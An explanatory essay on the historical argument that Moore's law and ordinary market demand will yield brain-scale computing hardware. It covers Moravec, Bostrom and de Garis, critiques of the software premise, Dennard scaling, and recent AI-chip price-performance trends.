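# Moore's Law and Market Demand as Drivers of Brain-Scale Computing

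## What does the argument claim, and who made it?

Since the 1970s, a small number of computer scientists and philosophers have argued that computers will reach the processing power of a human brain whether or not anybody sets out to build such a machine. Their reasoning is mostly economic. Chip makers keep improving their chips because a maker that falls behind loses customers, and customers keep paying for faster chips for their own ordinary reasons. If processing power keeps doubling every year or two, it will eventually pass any fixed level, including that of the brain. Some of these writers also conclude that machines as intelligent as people will follow, and that nobody will be able to stop them. Those are much bigger claims, and a reader can accept the hardware forecast while rejecting both.

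### The vocabulary

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip (or integrated circuit) is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors and the wiring between them. Computers calculate by flipping these switches, so a computer with more switches, or faster ones, does more work per second. The older measure of speed is MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. The usual measure now is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers with decimal points. The two units don't convert exactly, because many instructions involve no arithmetic. But a rough conversion is good enough here, since estimates of the brain's power differ by factors of a thousand.

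A brain-scale machine has enough processing power to do what a human brain does, given suitable software. Estimates of that power centre on 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. The term describes only the hardware, so a machine with that much power is brain-scale even if it only runs a payroll program.

Strictly, Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but people also use the name loosely for the exponential growth of computing power per dollar. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. He projected that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, reaching 65,000 in 1975, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years.

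The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued for the loose sense of Moore's law because engineers might find ways to get more computing that don't involve smaller transistors. In a 2000 postscript, he gave the example of a supercomputer IBM was working on, which would get its speed from massive parallelism (very many processors sharing the work) rather than from dramatically faster processors. The argument therefore depends on price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, rather than on the speed of a single processor.

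### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs on five premises:

1. Computing power per dollar grows exponentially.
2. Demand pays for each next step. Buyers want the faster machine enough to cover the cost of developing it.
3. The brain's processing power is finite, so computers will pass it.
4. Capable software follows cheap hardware.
5. Nobody can stop the process, or nobody will.

The argument concludes that brain-scale hardware will exist because computing power is growing, demand should keep it growing, and the brain's computing capacity is finite. Demand matters because if buyers lost interest in faster machines, there would be no money to develop the next generation of chips. Even with a finite target, hardware is guaranteed to reach brain scale only if computing power keeps doubling until it gets there.

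The conclusion that human-level machines will exist depends on all five. Somebody has to produce the software, and the people who would rather not have such machines have to fail, or not try. (Strictly, even the hardware forecast assumes that no government shuts down the chip industry. But few people have wanted to ban faster computers as such.)

If a given budget buys C operations per second today, the brain performs B, and C doubles every T years, then the same budget will buy brain-level computing power in T × log2(B/C) years. The blog post *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* quotes a simple example of this hardware forecast from 1994, by a writer named Eder. He estimated that the brain was about a million times as powerful as the computers of his day, and that computers doubled in capacity every two years. A million is about twenty doublings, so he expected computers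 to match the brain in about forty years.

Because this calculation uses the logarithm of the brain's computing power, even a large error in that estimate changes the wait only modestly. If the brain turns out to be ten times as powerful as assumed, the wait grows by 3.3 doublings, which Bostrom, using doubling times of twelve and eighteen months, put at three to five years. An error in the doubling time matters far more, because doubling it doubles the whole wait. Most of the risk in the hardware forecast therefore comes from the premise about growth, and little comes from the neuroscience.

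### Two meanings of "regardless of intent"

The claim that brain-scale computing will arrive regardless of intent may mean that nobody needs to aim for it. Firms keep buying faster machines to run their businesses, and households keep buying them for entertainment, until the machines on sale have the processing power of a brain. The claim may instead mean that brain-scale computing will arrive even if people try to prevent it.

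The claim about opposition does not follow from the by-product claim, because the fact that something happens without anyone intending it tells us very little about what would happen if many people tried to prevent it. Nobody burns coal in order to produce carbon dioxide, for example, but governments can still tax or cap the emissions.

The by-product claim has some independent support. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) describe a way to test trends like Moore's law by imagining that world history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They concluded that Moore's law seemed to depend mainly on a continuing market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. If that's right, no particular inventor, company or national project was essential, and the growth didn't depend on anybody's special purpose. But the thought experiment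 covers only slightly different histories, not ones in which a major government tries to halt the chip industry, so it doesn't support the claim about opposition.

The by-product claim also applies better to hardware than to minds. A games machine can be brain-scale without anyone intending it, but a program that thinks like a person is harder to imagine arising by accident, since somebody has to write it or train it. Human-level software could still be a by-product if commercial programs reached that level through a series of saleable improvements, none of which seemed decisive. Several of the people who made the argument expected roughly this.

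### Washing machines and the price of a switch

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) set out most of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he first wrote at Stanford in 1976. He was trying to make a vehicle steer itself by television camera, and his program needed several minutes to process each picture. He decided the problem was that the computers available to him were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match a nervous system at tasks like seeing.

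He looked at the price per electronic switch, which had fallen tenfold every five years since the early 1950s, counting gains in speed and reliability. The price fell faster whenever it became low enough to open a mass market, as it had with transistor radios in the early 1960s and was doing with pocket calculators and digital watches as he wrote. He thought the price could drop a hundredfold in five years at such times, and he expected processors for stoves, washing machines, sewing machines and cars to bring the biggest drop yet.

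He forecast from this that the price of computing would fall a thousandfold in ten years, by a factor of 100 in the first five and the ordinary factor of 10 in the next five. He roughly estimated that it would take a million small computers, at $1,000 each, to match a person. A million dollars bought only a thousand of them at the time of writing, but after the fall in price it would buy the equivalent of a million.

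In Moravec's account, people who buy sewing machines help pay for the development of artificial minds, though nobody buys one for that purpose. This is about the purest version of the claim that artificial minds are a by-product of ordinary consumer demand.

The ten-year prediction was wrong. By Moravec's own later figures, the most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and still fell short of the brain's computing power by a factor of somewhat less than a hundred. Prices don't explain the whole error, because he had also revised his estimate of the brain's power since making the prediction. The form of the reasoning survived, which was to take the falling price of computing, attribute it to mass markets, and calculate the year when a chosen sum of money would buy computing power equal to the brain's.

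### Which machine has to reach brain scale?

The choice of that sum matters a lot. In 1978 Moravec had a million-dollar machine in mind, but *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) lowered the threshold to $1,000. Moravec expected supercomputers to pass the brain's processing power within a decade, but he thought this would make no difference to AI because nobody would use them for it. The owner of a rare twenty-million-dollar machine, he argued, would have no reason to use it to imitate one human being when there are millions of inexpensive real ones. The machine would go to physicists, who had calculations that nothing cheaper could do. Human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000".

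Moravec was generalising from experience. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the paper, wondered whether the field could have sped itself up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest. Moravec replied that AI had never had the money. Even the few millions the field had spent on computers over decades wouldn't have bought one serious supercomputer. Most supercomputers were in national laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, or at the National Security Agency, breaking codes. Confiscating the equipment of 99% of AI sites would have given the remaining 1% a hundredfold increase in power, or about seven years' head start, and the political backlash would probably have cut the field's funding by 90%.

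Still, the $1,000 figure looks too strict. Moravec didn't derive it, and an employer in a rich country pays a person far more than $1,000 a year, so a machine that did a person's work would pay for itself at many times that price. His paper also lists exceptions to the criterion. Computer chess got time on the largest machines because winning was good advertising for their makers, and oil prospecting and intelligence gathering got it because they earned a high return. The rest of AI was held back because its results weren't worth much to anyone with a supercomputer, which could change.

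The same paper gives another reason to doubt the criterion. Moravec pointed out that a robot's learning, unlike an animal's, can be copied from one machine to another. He imagined big computers at the factory, perhaps supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of anything that would fit in a robot, working through large sets of training examples and passing the results to many cheap machines. In that case, the twenty-million-dollar machine would produce a master copy rather than a single imitation human, and its owner could spread the cost over every copy sold. Moravec doesn't seem to have applied this idea to his argument about price.

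Bostrom looked at the largest machines from the start. In his 2000 postscript, he wrote that the relevant question was how much computing one could buy for, say, $100 million. He saw the problem that bothered Moravec but treated it as a delay. He expected the first brain-scale machines to be the best experimental supercomputers in the world, and thought AI researchers might wait up to another decade for theirs, or less if funders came to appreciate what was at stake.

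A $100 million machine costs 100,000 times as much as a $1,000 one. Closing that gap takes nearly 17 doublings of price-performance, or about 17 years if it doubles every year and 25 if it doubles every eighteen months. The choice between these budgets explains most of the difference between Bostrom's earliest date for the hardware (2004) and Moravec's (the 2020s), since both men based those dates on the same figure for the brain, about 10^14 operations per second. In a later note on his own forecasts, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec still measured progress by a $1,000 machine, which he expected by about 2030.

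The budget also affects what "regardless of intent" can mean. At $1,000, a brain-scale machine would be a consumer product that millions of people owned for all sorts of reasons, and it's hard to see who could recall it. At $100 million, it would have a handful of possible buyers, whom a government could watch much more easily. The machine might still be a by-product of work on something else, since the US government ordered one of Bostrom's examples, at $94 million, for work on its nuclear weapons.

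### Rivals, buyers and objectors

All these authors explain the growth by competition. Moravec, in 1998, described a doubling every two years after the Second World War that became "an industry given". Companies tried to beat it in order to grow, and lost business if they couldn't keep up. Hugo de Garis, who ran a group at Utah State University that was trying to build artificial brains, made the same argument from a chief executive's point of view in *The Artilect War* (2001). He wrote that if a competitor in Silicon Valley brings out a chip 30% faster than yours, six months before you, your company will probably go out of business, because everyone wants the faster computer.

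He named no actual firm, and the story is more illustration than evidence. It does show why any one executive's wishes might not matter. An executive who slowed down on principle would put their company in the same position as the doomed one in the story. At a doubling time of eighteen months, a 30% advantage is about seven months of progress, so that company is only about a year behind.

De Garis expected people to replace household robots every few years, as they do personal computers, because newer models would speak better and understand more. He added a military motive, since neither the United States nor China could let the other have the more intelligent soldier robots. Bostrom gave much the same reasons in 1998, in a section on the demand for superintelligence, by which he meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He cited competition,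 profit, strong military interest, and consumer demand for better medicines and entertainment and for relief from dull or dangerous work. He also observed that each step pays for itself and that there is no natural point at which an opponent could plausibly say that development should go no further.

Moravec and Bostrom differ on whether anyone could stop the process. In 1978 Moravec mostly argued that people shouldn't try, because he considered hobbling the growth of a machine culture "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide". Bostrom thought the forces behind AI would easily overpower any resistance until AI reached human equivalence. Beyond that point he could imagine strong political opposition, though he thought development would probably continue anyway.

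De Garis's position is the hardest to establish. He wrote that the rise of artificial brains "seems unstoppable" unless a mass political movement forms to block it, but he spent much of the book on such a movement and the war he expected it to fight. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), an essay from the same year, called the outcome probably inevitable but also made it conditional on humanity choosing to allow it. These statements are more or less consistent if we read him as making two forecasts. For about thirty years, brain-like computers would be too useful for anyone to suppress. After that, people would notice how clever the machines had become, and the outcome would be open. On this reading, he held the by-product claim firmly but applied the claim about opposition only to the first period.

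### The missing step, and Bostrom's hedges

Critics of the argument mainly criticized its premise about software. Armstrong and Sotala called this pattern "Moore's law hence AI" and objected to it by distinguishing grind from insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind, which is progress through hard work and money, but bad at predicting insight, which is progress through unexpected new ideas. Moore's law may be the best example of grind. Forecasters who predict the date of human-level AI from a hardware curve treat AI as pure grind. Armstrong and Sotala argued that this is legitimate only if the forecasters have shown that AI needs no new insights, which they often haven't tried to do.

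*The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the hardware trend. The post also criticizes an essay from the 1970s in which Moravec wrote, "Suppose further that software development keeps pace". He justified this assumption by saying that big computers are great programming aids. The post objects that hardware and software have no common scale for judging whether one keeps pace with the other, and that a forecaster who knows software matters should model its progress too.

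De Garis had heard the objection from colleagues, and he partly agreed with it. He wrote in the essay that speed and size were necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. He argued that evolution had already assembled molecules into a thinking creature, so scientists would eventually work out how to do it too, with the help of molecular-scale tools for exploring the brain. He may be right, but this is a forecast about neuroscience, and we can't use Moore's law to predict when it will come true.

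Armstrong and Sotala cited Bostrom's paper as an instance of the pattern, which is a little unfair because Bostrom devoted a long section to software. He argued that researchers could copy the brain's learning rules without completely understanding the brain. He estimated that the necessary neuroscience would take fifteen years, but called this "a wild guess".

In 1997 he wrote that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years or so, to about 2012. He meant that nobody could use it to argue that growth would continue after that, not that growth would stop. Later forecasts would have to start from what is physically feasible. From studies of feasibility we can learn at best what will happen if people want it to happen, but not when. He also had a doubt about demand. A modern chip factory could already cost over $2 billion, and the industry was spending $20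 to $30 billion a year on research and development. That funding would level out sooner or later, which could slow the pace.

In March 2008 he added a postscript to explain the paper's opening line, apparently because readers had taken the paper as a prediction. The line promised to outline "the case for" superhuman AI within the first third of the century, and he had chosen the word "case" deliberately because one could also outline a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

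## How did chips keep getting faster and cheaper?

For about forty years, most of the growth in computing power per dollar came from smaller transistors. A smaller transistor was cheaper and faster, and a chip full of them gave off no more heat than before. The gains in speed largely stopped in the mid-2000s. Chip makers have since put more transistors on each chip and run them in parallel, increasingly on the one kind of calculation that AI needs. Computing power per dollar has kept growing, though more slowly than forecasters in the 1990s expected.

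### The cheapest chip

Moore wrote his 1965 article to persuade engineers that integrated circuits would become cheap, which was not at all clear at the time. He recalled in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview in Scientific American, that most early circuits had gone into expensive machines such as Minuteman missiles.

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) argued that the cost of a single component, such as a transistor or a resistor, depends on how many components share a chip. A piece of silicon in its package costs about the same whether it holds ten components or twenty, so adding components makes each one cheaper. But each added component also raises the chance of a defect, and one defect can ruin the chip. Past a certain number of components, the losses from faulty chips outweigh the savings.

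A simple model (not Moore's own) shows how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Suppose a chip costs A dollars to make, holds N components, and works only if all of them work. If each component fails with a small probability d, about e^(−dN) of the chips work, so each component in a working chip costs A / (N × e^(−dN)). That cost is lowest when N = 1/d. If engineers halve the failure rate, the design with the lowest cost per component has twice as many components, and each one costs half as much.

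Moore expected the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component to keep doubling every year. He put this number at 50 in 1965 and projected about 1,000 for 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. He thought even the 65,000 he projected for 1975 would require no new science. Manufacturers were already precise enough to fit a quarter of a million components into a square inch, so 65,000 would take up only about a quarter of a square inch. They still had to reduce defects, which he considered a matter of engineering effort.

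This first version of Moore's law describes the chip with the lowest cost per component. A factory could always make a more complicated chip, but each component would cost more.

### From one year to two, and the 18-month version

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), Moore identified the sources of this growth. Annual doubling since 1959 had increased the number of components 65,000-fold. Bigger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, a combined factor of 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to designers' cleverness, mostly in eliminating wasted space on the chip.

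The gains from clever design were about to run out. The densest chips of the day, memories of a type called the charge-coupled device (CCD), already packed their elements right up against one another, and Moore thought better packing could contribute at most another factor of four. Bigger chips and finer lines alone had given 640-fold growth in sixteen years, a doubling every 1.7 years. He forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

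Moore was right about the pace but partly wrong about the reason. In a public conversation transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005), he explained that slight radioactivity in the packaging material caused errors in CCD memories, and the product failed. Mollick (2006), who studied the history of the law at MIT, found that growth therefore slowed almost at once instead of over five years, so real chips held fewer components than Moore had forecast. In Mollick's 43 data points for memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, density doubled about every 26 months.

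Mollick concluded that Moore's law is a succession of different laws, which people revised as the industry changed. Moore himself halved his projected growth rate after ten years, when he looked at what engineers were doing. The early curve also looks smooth partly because his 1975 graph leaves out chips that came nowhere near the practical limit, and so has no points for 1965 to 1968. These are reasons not to trust the curve by itself when forecasting brain-scale hardware.

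The popular figure of 18 months came from Dave House, Moore's colleague at Intel. Moore told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months," and The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes him crediting House. House reasoned that the number of transistors was doubling every two years while each transistor was also getting faster, so computer performance would double every 18 months. At that rate, performance grows about 2.5-fold in two years. Doubling the number of transistors accounts for a factor of 2, so each transistor must also become about 26% faster over the same period. House's performance forecast therefore depended on transistors continuing to speed up.

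### Why smaller transistors ran faster without more heat

Most modern transistors have a gate, an electrode that sits on a thin insulator above a channel in the silicon. Current flows through the channel when the gate's voltage rises above a level called the threshold, and almost stops when the voltage drops back below it.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor. They divided every dimension and voltage by the same factor, k, and multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. The electric field inside the transistor stays the same because the voltage and the distance it acts across shrink by the same factor. From one generation of chips to the next, k has typically been 1.4.

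The rest is arithmetic, and National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives most of it:

1. A transistor's length and width both fall to 1/k, so it takes up 1/k² of the area, and k² as many fit on the same chip.
2. Capacitance, the charge that a transistor and its wiring hold per volt, falls to 1/k because the wires are shorter.
3. To switch, a transistor has to move a charge equal to capacitance × voltage, which falls to 1/k². The current that moves this charge falls only to 1/k. Each switch therefore takes 1/k of the time, and the chip's clock frequency (the number of steps it takes per second) can rise by k.
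4. Power is capacitance × voltage² × frequency. For one transistor, that comes to (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k².
5. Each unit of area now holds k² transistors that each use 1/k² of the power, so heat per unit of area doesn't change.

With k = 1.4, a new generation fit twice as many transistors in the same area of silicon, and they ran 40% faster on the same total power. That area could therefore do up to 2.8 times as much work without extra cooling. Moore had noted in 1965 that shrinking would allow higher speeds for the same power per unit area, but he hadn't derived it.

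Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with k = 5. They shrank the channel from 5 micrometres to 1 and the insulator from 1,000 ångströms to 200. The small transistor's measured currents and voltages were close to a fifth of the large one's, as the theory predicted.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

The 1974 paper also described an exception, the small current that leaks through a transistor below its threshold voltage. This leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the threshold, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. Designers could in principle compensate by cooling the chip by the same factor k, but Dennard and colleagues pointed out that this would upset other parts of the scaling. At room temperature, designers had to accept the leakage.

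For a long time, the current leaking through switched-off transistors was too small to matter. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, explained why it had become a problem. In one of the paper's examples, cutting leakage a hundredfold requires raising the threshold voltage by about 160 millivolts. By the same relation, each 80-millivolt reduction in the threshold increases leakage tenfold. Once the threshold can't be lowered further, reducing the supply voltage still saves energy but makes the transistors slower.

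Microprocessors ran on 5 volts until the mid-1990s. Their voltage then fell in step with transistor size, to roughly 1.3 volts in what the industry called the 130-nanometre generation, and barely fell after that. By then, chips were also producing as much heat as designers could allow. Designers had been doubling the clock frequency each generation instead of raising it by the 40% that Dennard's rule allows, and heat per unit of area had risen thirtyfold.

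We can rerun the calculation with the voltage fixed. The table gives the factor by which each quantity changes in one generation, with k = 1.4.

| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock still rises | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Heat per unit area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

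If heat doubles every generation, it soon exceeds what affordable cooling can remove, so chip makers stopped raising the clock frequency. The Chip Letter dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2006. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 gigahertz (billion steps per second) in 2004, and its fastest twenty years later ran at about 6 gigahertz. If the frequency had risen 40% every two years, it would have passed 100 gigahertz.

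Holding the clock steady isn't quite enough, since heat per unit of area still rises by 40% (last column of the table). Transistor counts still kept growing after 2006 because designers left parts of each chip idle at any given moment and found other ways to save power. Rambus, a chip technology company, quotes the Intel engineer Mark Bohr, who pointed to new materials and to transistors with more than one gate. A gate that surrounds the channel on several sides shuts it off more completely, so less current leaks. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt, which would be right if all the transistors kept switching at full speed.

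### Many slower processors

Smaller transistors were still useful after clock speeds stopped rising because two slow circuits can do the work of one fast circuit on less power. Horowitz and colleagues recommended this approach for work that divides into independent parts. An arithmetic unit with capacitance C, voltage V and frequency f uses CV²f of power. Two such units at half the frequency do the same amount of work and use 2C × V² × f/2, which is the same power. But a slower circuit can run on a lower voltage. If the voltage drops by 20%, power falls to 0.8², or 64% of what it was. The two units need twice as much silicon area as one, but shrinking transistors kept increasing the number of circuits that fit in a given area.

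Dividing up a program's work fails when each step needs the result of the step before. Handing out the work and collecting the results also adds some overhead. Makers of general-purpose processors used this method only to a limited extent, putting first two and later dozens of complete processors, or cores, on one chip.

Graphics chips went much further. To draw a picture, a computer calculates the colours of millions of dots, and it can do most of these calculations independently. A graphics chip can therefore devote its silicon to thousands of simple arithmetic units, with much less of the complex circuitry that speeds up a single sequence of instructions. The same design suits neural networks, the programs behind current AI, because they spend most of their time multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and each entry in the result can be calculated independently. Our World in Data's *GPU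 computational performance per dollar* (2025) describes graphics chips as the primary hardware for training AI systems.

Until about 2006, under Dennard scaling, an old program ran faster on a new chip without any changes. Since then, the large gains have gone to programs that can split their work into thousands of pieces.

### What made AI chips better

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, used a dataset of more than 170 AI chips and found that their speed on 16-bit numbers rose 36% a year. Rahman attributed the trend to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements, and designs specialised for AI, and noted that matrix units and new number formats added further gains.

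A matrix unit (Nvidia calls its version a tensor core) multiplies whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction. An ordinary arithmetic unit needs an instruction for every step, and fetching instructions and moving data around can take more energy than the arithmetic itself. Matrix units reduce this overhead, but they are little use for anything except matrix calculations.

The gain from number formats comes from rounding. A 16-bit number uses half as many bits (zeros and ones) as a 32-bit number, so it is less exact, but it needs less storage and circuitry, and the same silicon can process more of them per second. Neural networks tolerate coarse rounding surprisingly well. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the dataset Rahman used, observes that AI developers have been moving to lower-precision formats as new hardware supports them.

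Chip makers have also started to sell more silicon in each package. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is a single piece of silicon with 80 billion transistors. Its successors in the Blackwell generation join two large pieces in one package, for a total of 208 billion. Both generations use closely related versions of the same manufacturing process, so most of the additional transistors came from adding silicon rather than shrinking the transistors. The second piece makes the chip faster but also adds to its cost, so buyers do not necessarily get more computing per dollar.

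### Do transistors still get smaller and cheaper?

Transistors are still getting smaller, but by less than process names suggest. The Chip Letter explains that neighbouring gates on a "5-nanometre" chip are 48 nanometres apart and neighbouring wires are 36. The names stopped matching physical dimensions about two decades ago.

Transistors have kept shrinking despite several predictions that they would stop. According to Fortune (2024), some experts had expected the shrinking to end in 2010, when the leading process was 28 nanometres, and others in 2020, when it was 5 nanometres. In October 2024, Intel's newest process was 1.8 nanometres, with a 1.4-nanometre process to follow. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, had planned to start producing 2-nanometre chips in 2025, and by early 2026 both companies were making chips at about 2 nanometres.

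But the pace has slowed. In 2015, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that each advance was taking closer to two and a half years than two (Fortune, 2015). Over ten years, that slowdown cuts growth from 32-fold to 16-fold.

It is much harder to say whether transistors are still getting cheaper. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which would nearly halve the cost of a transistor each time. In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead, while Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, called it alive and well. Digital Trends interpreted Huang's claim as being about cost and as a way to justify charging more for graphics chips.

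The two men could both have been right. If a new process fits twice as many transistors on a wafer (the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips) but each wafer costs twice as much to make, density doubles while the cost per transistor stays the same. Both men also had products to sell. Chip makers generally keep their cost per transistor secret, so it isn't clear whether the leading processes of 2026 still lower it.

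### What a dollar buys

The forecast of brain-scale hardware depends more on the cost of a calculation than on the cost of a transistor. Calculations can keep getting cheaper even if transistors don't, as long as designers get more work out of each transistor.

Epoch AI has measured this for AI chips. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it added up the performance of all the chips sold and divided by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars:

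performance per dollar = Σ (performance of each chip × units sold) / Σ (price of each chip × units sold)

The calculation covers 24 kinds of chip and weights each by how much buyers spent on it, so even an excellent chip has little effect on the result if few people bought it.

Epoch AI defined a chip's performance as its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second therefore scores the same as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Halving the precision raises the score only if the speed more than doubles. A developer whose model works equally well with 8-bit numbers gets a further gain that the score leaves out. Our World in Data instead compares chips by their 32-bit performance, but modern AI training mostly uses numbers with fewer bits, which chips process faster.

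Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That is a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives this rate as the current one. (The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows much faster, at 2.5 times a year, because spending is growing too.)

The index grew 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year. A given chip's performance per dollar changes little while it is on sale. The H100's improved by only a quarter in three years, as its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation lowered the real price further. The index jumped because buyers switched to newer chips. In the third quarter of 2024, they spent $23 billion on the H100 and the similar H200, and nothing on Blackwell chips. In the last quarter of 2025, they spent $0.6 billion on the older pair and more than $47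 billion on two Blackwell models, which offered 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar.

Three years of data with one big switch in the middle are weak evidence for an exponential trend. The fitted rate also depends on the method. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold rise, or about 40% a year.

Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times higher, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. This matches the short-run figure partly by luck, because 2025 came just after a jump. If we stop at the H100 in early 2024, the gain over the P100 is about 14-fold in eight years, or 39% a year. A long-run rate of between 40% and 50% a year seems reasonable.

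The 200-fold gain in performance also gives a rough idea of how much came from design. At Rahman's rate of 36% a year, a chip would become only about 16 times faster in nine years. The comparison is imprecise because his figure describes a trend across many chips, while the 200-fold gain is between two flagships. But it suggests that design changes such as matrix units and larger packages contributed a great deal.

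These prices cover only the chip or card, not the server, and the performance figures are theoretical peaks that real programs seldom reach. The prices also include the sellers' profits. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners for its own chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. Tougher competition could therefore raise performance per dollar even if the chips didn't improve.

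In the late 1990s, Moravec observed computing power per dollar doubling every 12 months. At that rate, it would have grown 512-fold in the nine years between the P100 and the GB300. It actually grew 37-fold, which is less than even the 64-fold growth expected from the commonly cited doubling time of 18 months. The comparison is imperfect because Moravec measured whole general-purpose computers, while AI chips are especially good at one kind of work, but this difference should, if anything, have favored the AI chips.

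At Epoch AI's slower rate, engineers would need about 28 years to cut the price of a $100 million machine's computing power to $1,000, instead of 17 years at Moravec's rate.

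## How does demand for ordinary products lead to more powerful machines?

Chip makers paid for smaller transistors, and for the parallel designs that came after them, largely out of what customers spent on earlier chips. Those customers wanted pocket calculators, office computers and video games, and few of them cared about artificial minds. Their money went round a loop:

1. Sales of today's chips pay for research and new factories.
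2. The research and the factories make computing cheaper.
3. Cheaper computing becomes worth using in products where it used to cost too much.
4. Those products bring in new customers, so sales rise.

The loop depends on large sales because chip makers have to spend so much before they sell anything. A $2 billion factory, roughly the price Bostrom gave in the late 1990s, adds $200 to the cost of each chip if it makes ten million chips in its lifetime, but only $20 if it makes a hundred million. The design cost per chip falls with volume in the same way.

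Chip factories have become much more expensive to build. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the economics of reading DNA, cites Rock's law, an industry rule that the cost of a factory doubles about every four years. The rule can't have held until 2025, because starting from Bostrom's figure, it would put a factory that year at about $250 billion, far more than any company has paid for one. But costs rose enough that a chip maker whose sales stayed flat would eventually have been unable to afford its next factory.

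The prices of AI chips give some idea of how much a sale can contribute to research. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to manufacture. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. The difference is an upper limit on the contribution to research, because it has to cover Nvidia's other expenses as well as the design of the next chip, and shareholders keep a good part of it.

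When the price of computing halves, the industry's revenue grows only if people buy more than twice as much. If they buy only 50% more, revenue falls by a quarter. Demand for most goods, such as bread, doesn't rise enough to make up for such a price cut. Demand for computing did for long periods because each fall in price opened up new uses, as it had with Moravec's radios and calculators.

### Why a single company can't slow down

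De Garis's story of the doomed chip company is invented, but Moore described the real pressure from the leading company's side. He told Fortune (2002) that "copy exactly", Intel's method for bringing new factories to full production quickly, took a couple of years out of the life of each generation of products, which let Intel set a faster pace for its competitors to keep up with.

By a rough calculation, a chip company that stops improving its products could lose its profit within four years. Suppose two companies sell equally good chips for $100 each, and each chip costs $25 to make (a gross margin of 75%, about what Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia). One company keeps raising its performance per dollar by 49% a year, the recent rate for AI chips, while the other stops developing new chips. After two years, the second company has to charge $45 to offer customers the same value, and its gross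 profit per chip has fallen from $75 to $20. After four years, it would have to charge $20, which is less than the chip costs to make.

A chip manufacturer can stop developing more advanced processes and survive, but its withdrawal doesn't stop its competitors. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes but kept making chips with older ones, which many products still need. TSMC, Samsung and Intel continued developing more advanced ones.

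### Moore's law as a timetable

Competition explains why companies hurried, but they kept so close to one curve for so long partly because they could all see it. In his interview with Scientific American, Moore called his law in one respect "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because people knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and put in the effort to do so.

Moore gave the example of Japanese memory chip makers. The industry had seemed to them to move more or less at random, which did not suit their top-down companies. Then they noticed that each generation of memory held four times as much as the one before: 1 megabit, then 4, then 16, then 64. Once they could use this pattern to predict where the industry was going, Moore said, they became formidable competitors.

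A shared timetable also helps companies that depend on one another. A chip maker buys its machines and materials from other firms, which have to start work years before anyone can use the results. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it finishes two years early, and delays everyone else if it finishes late. They can all plan for the same date if they expect the next generation in two years. American chip makers formalised the timetable through their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which published roadmaps of what each generation would require.

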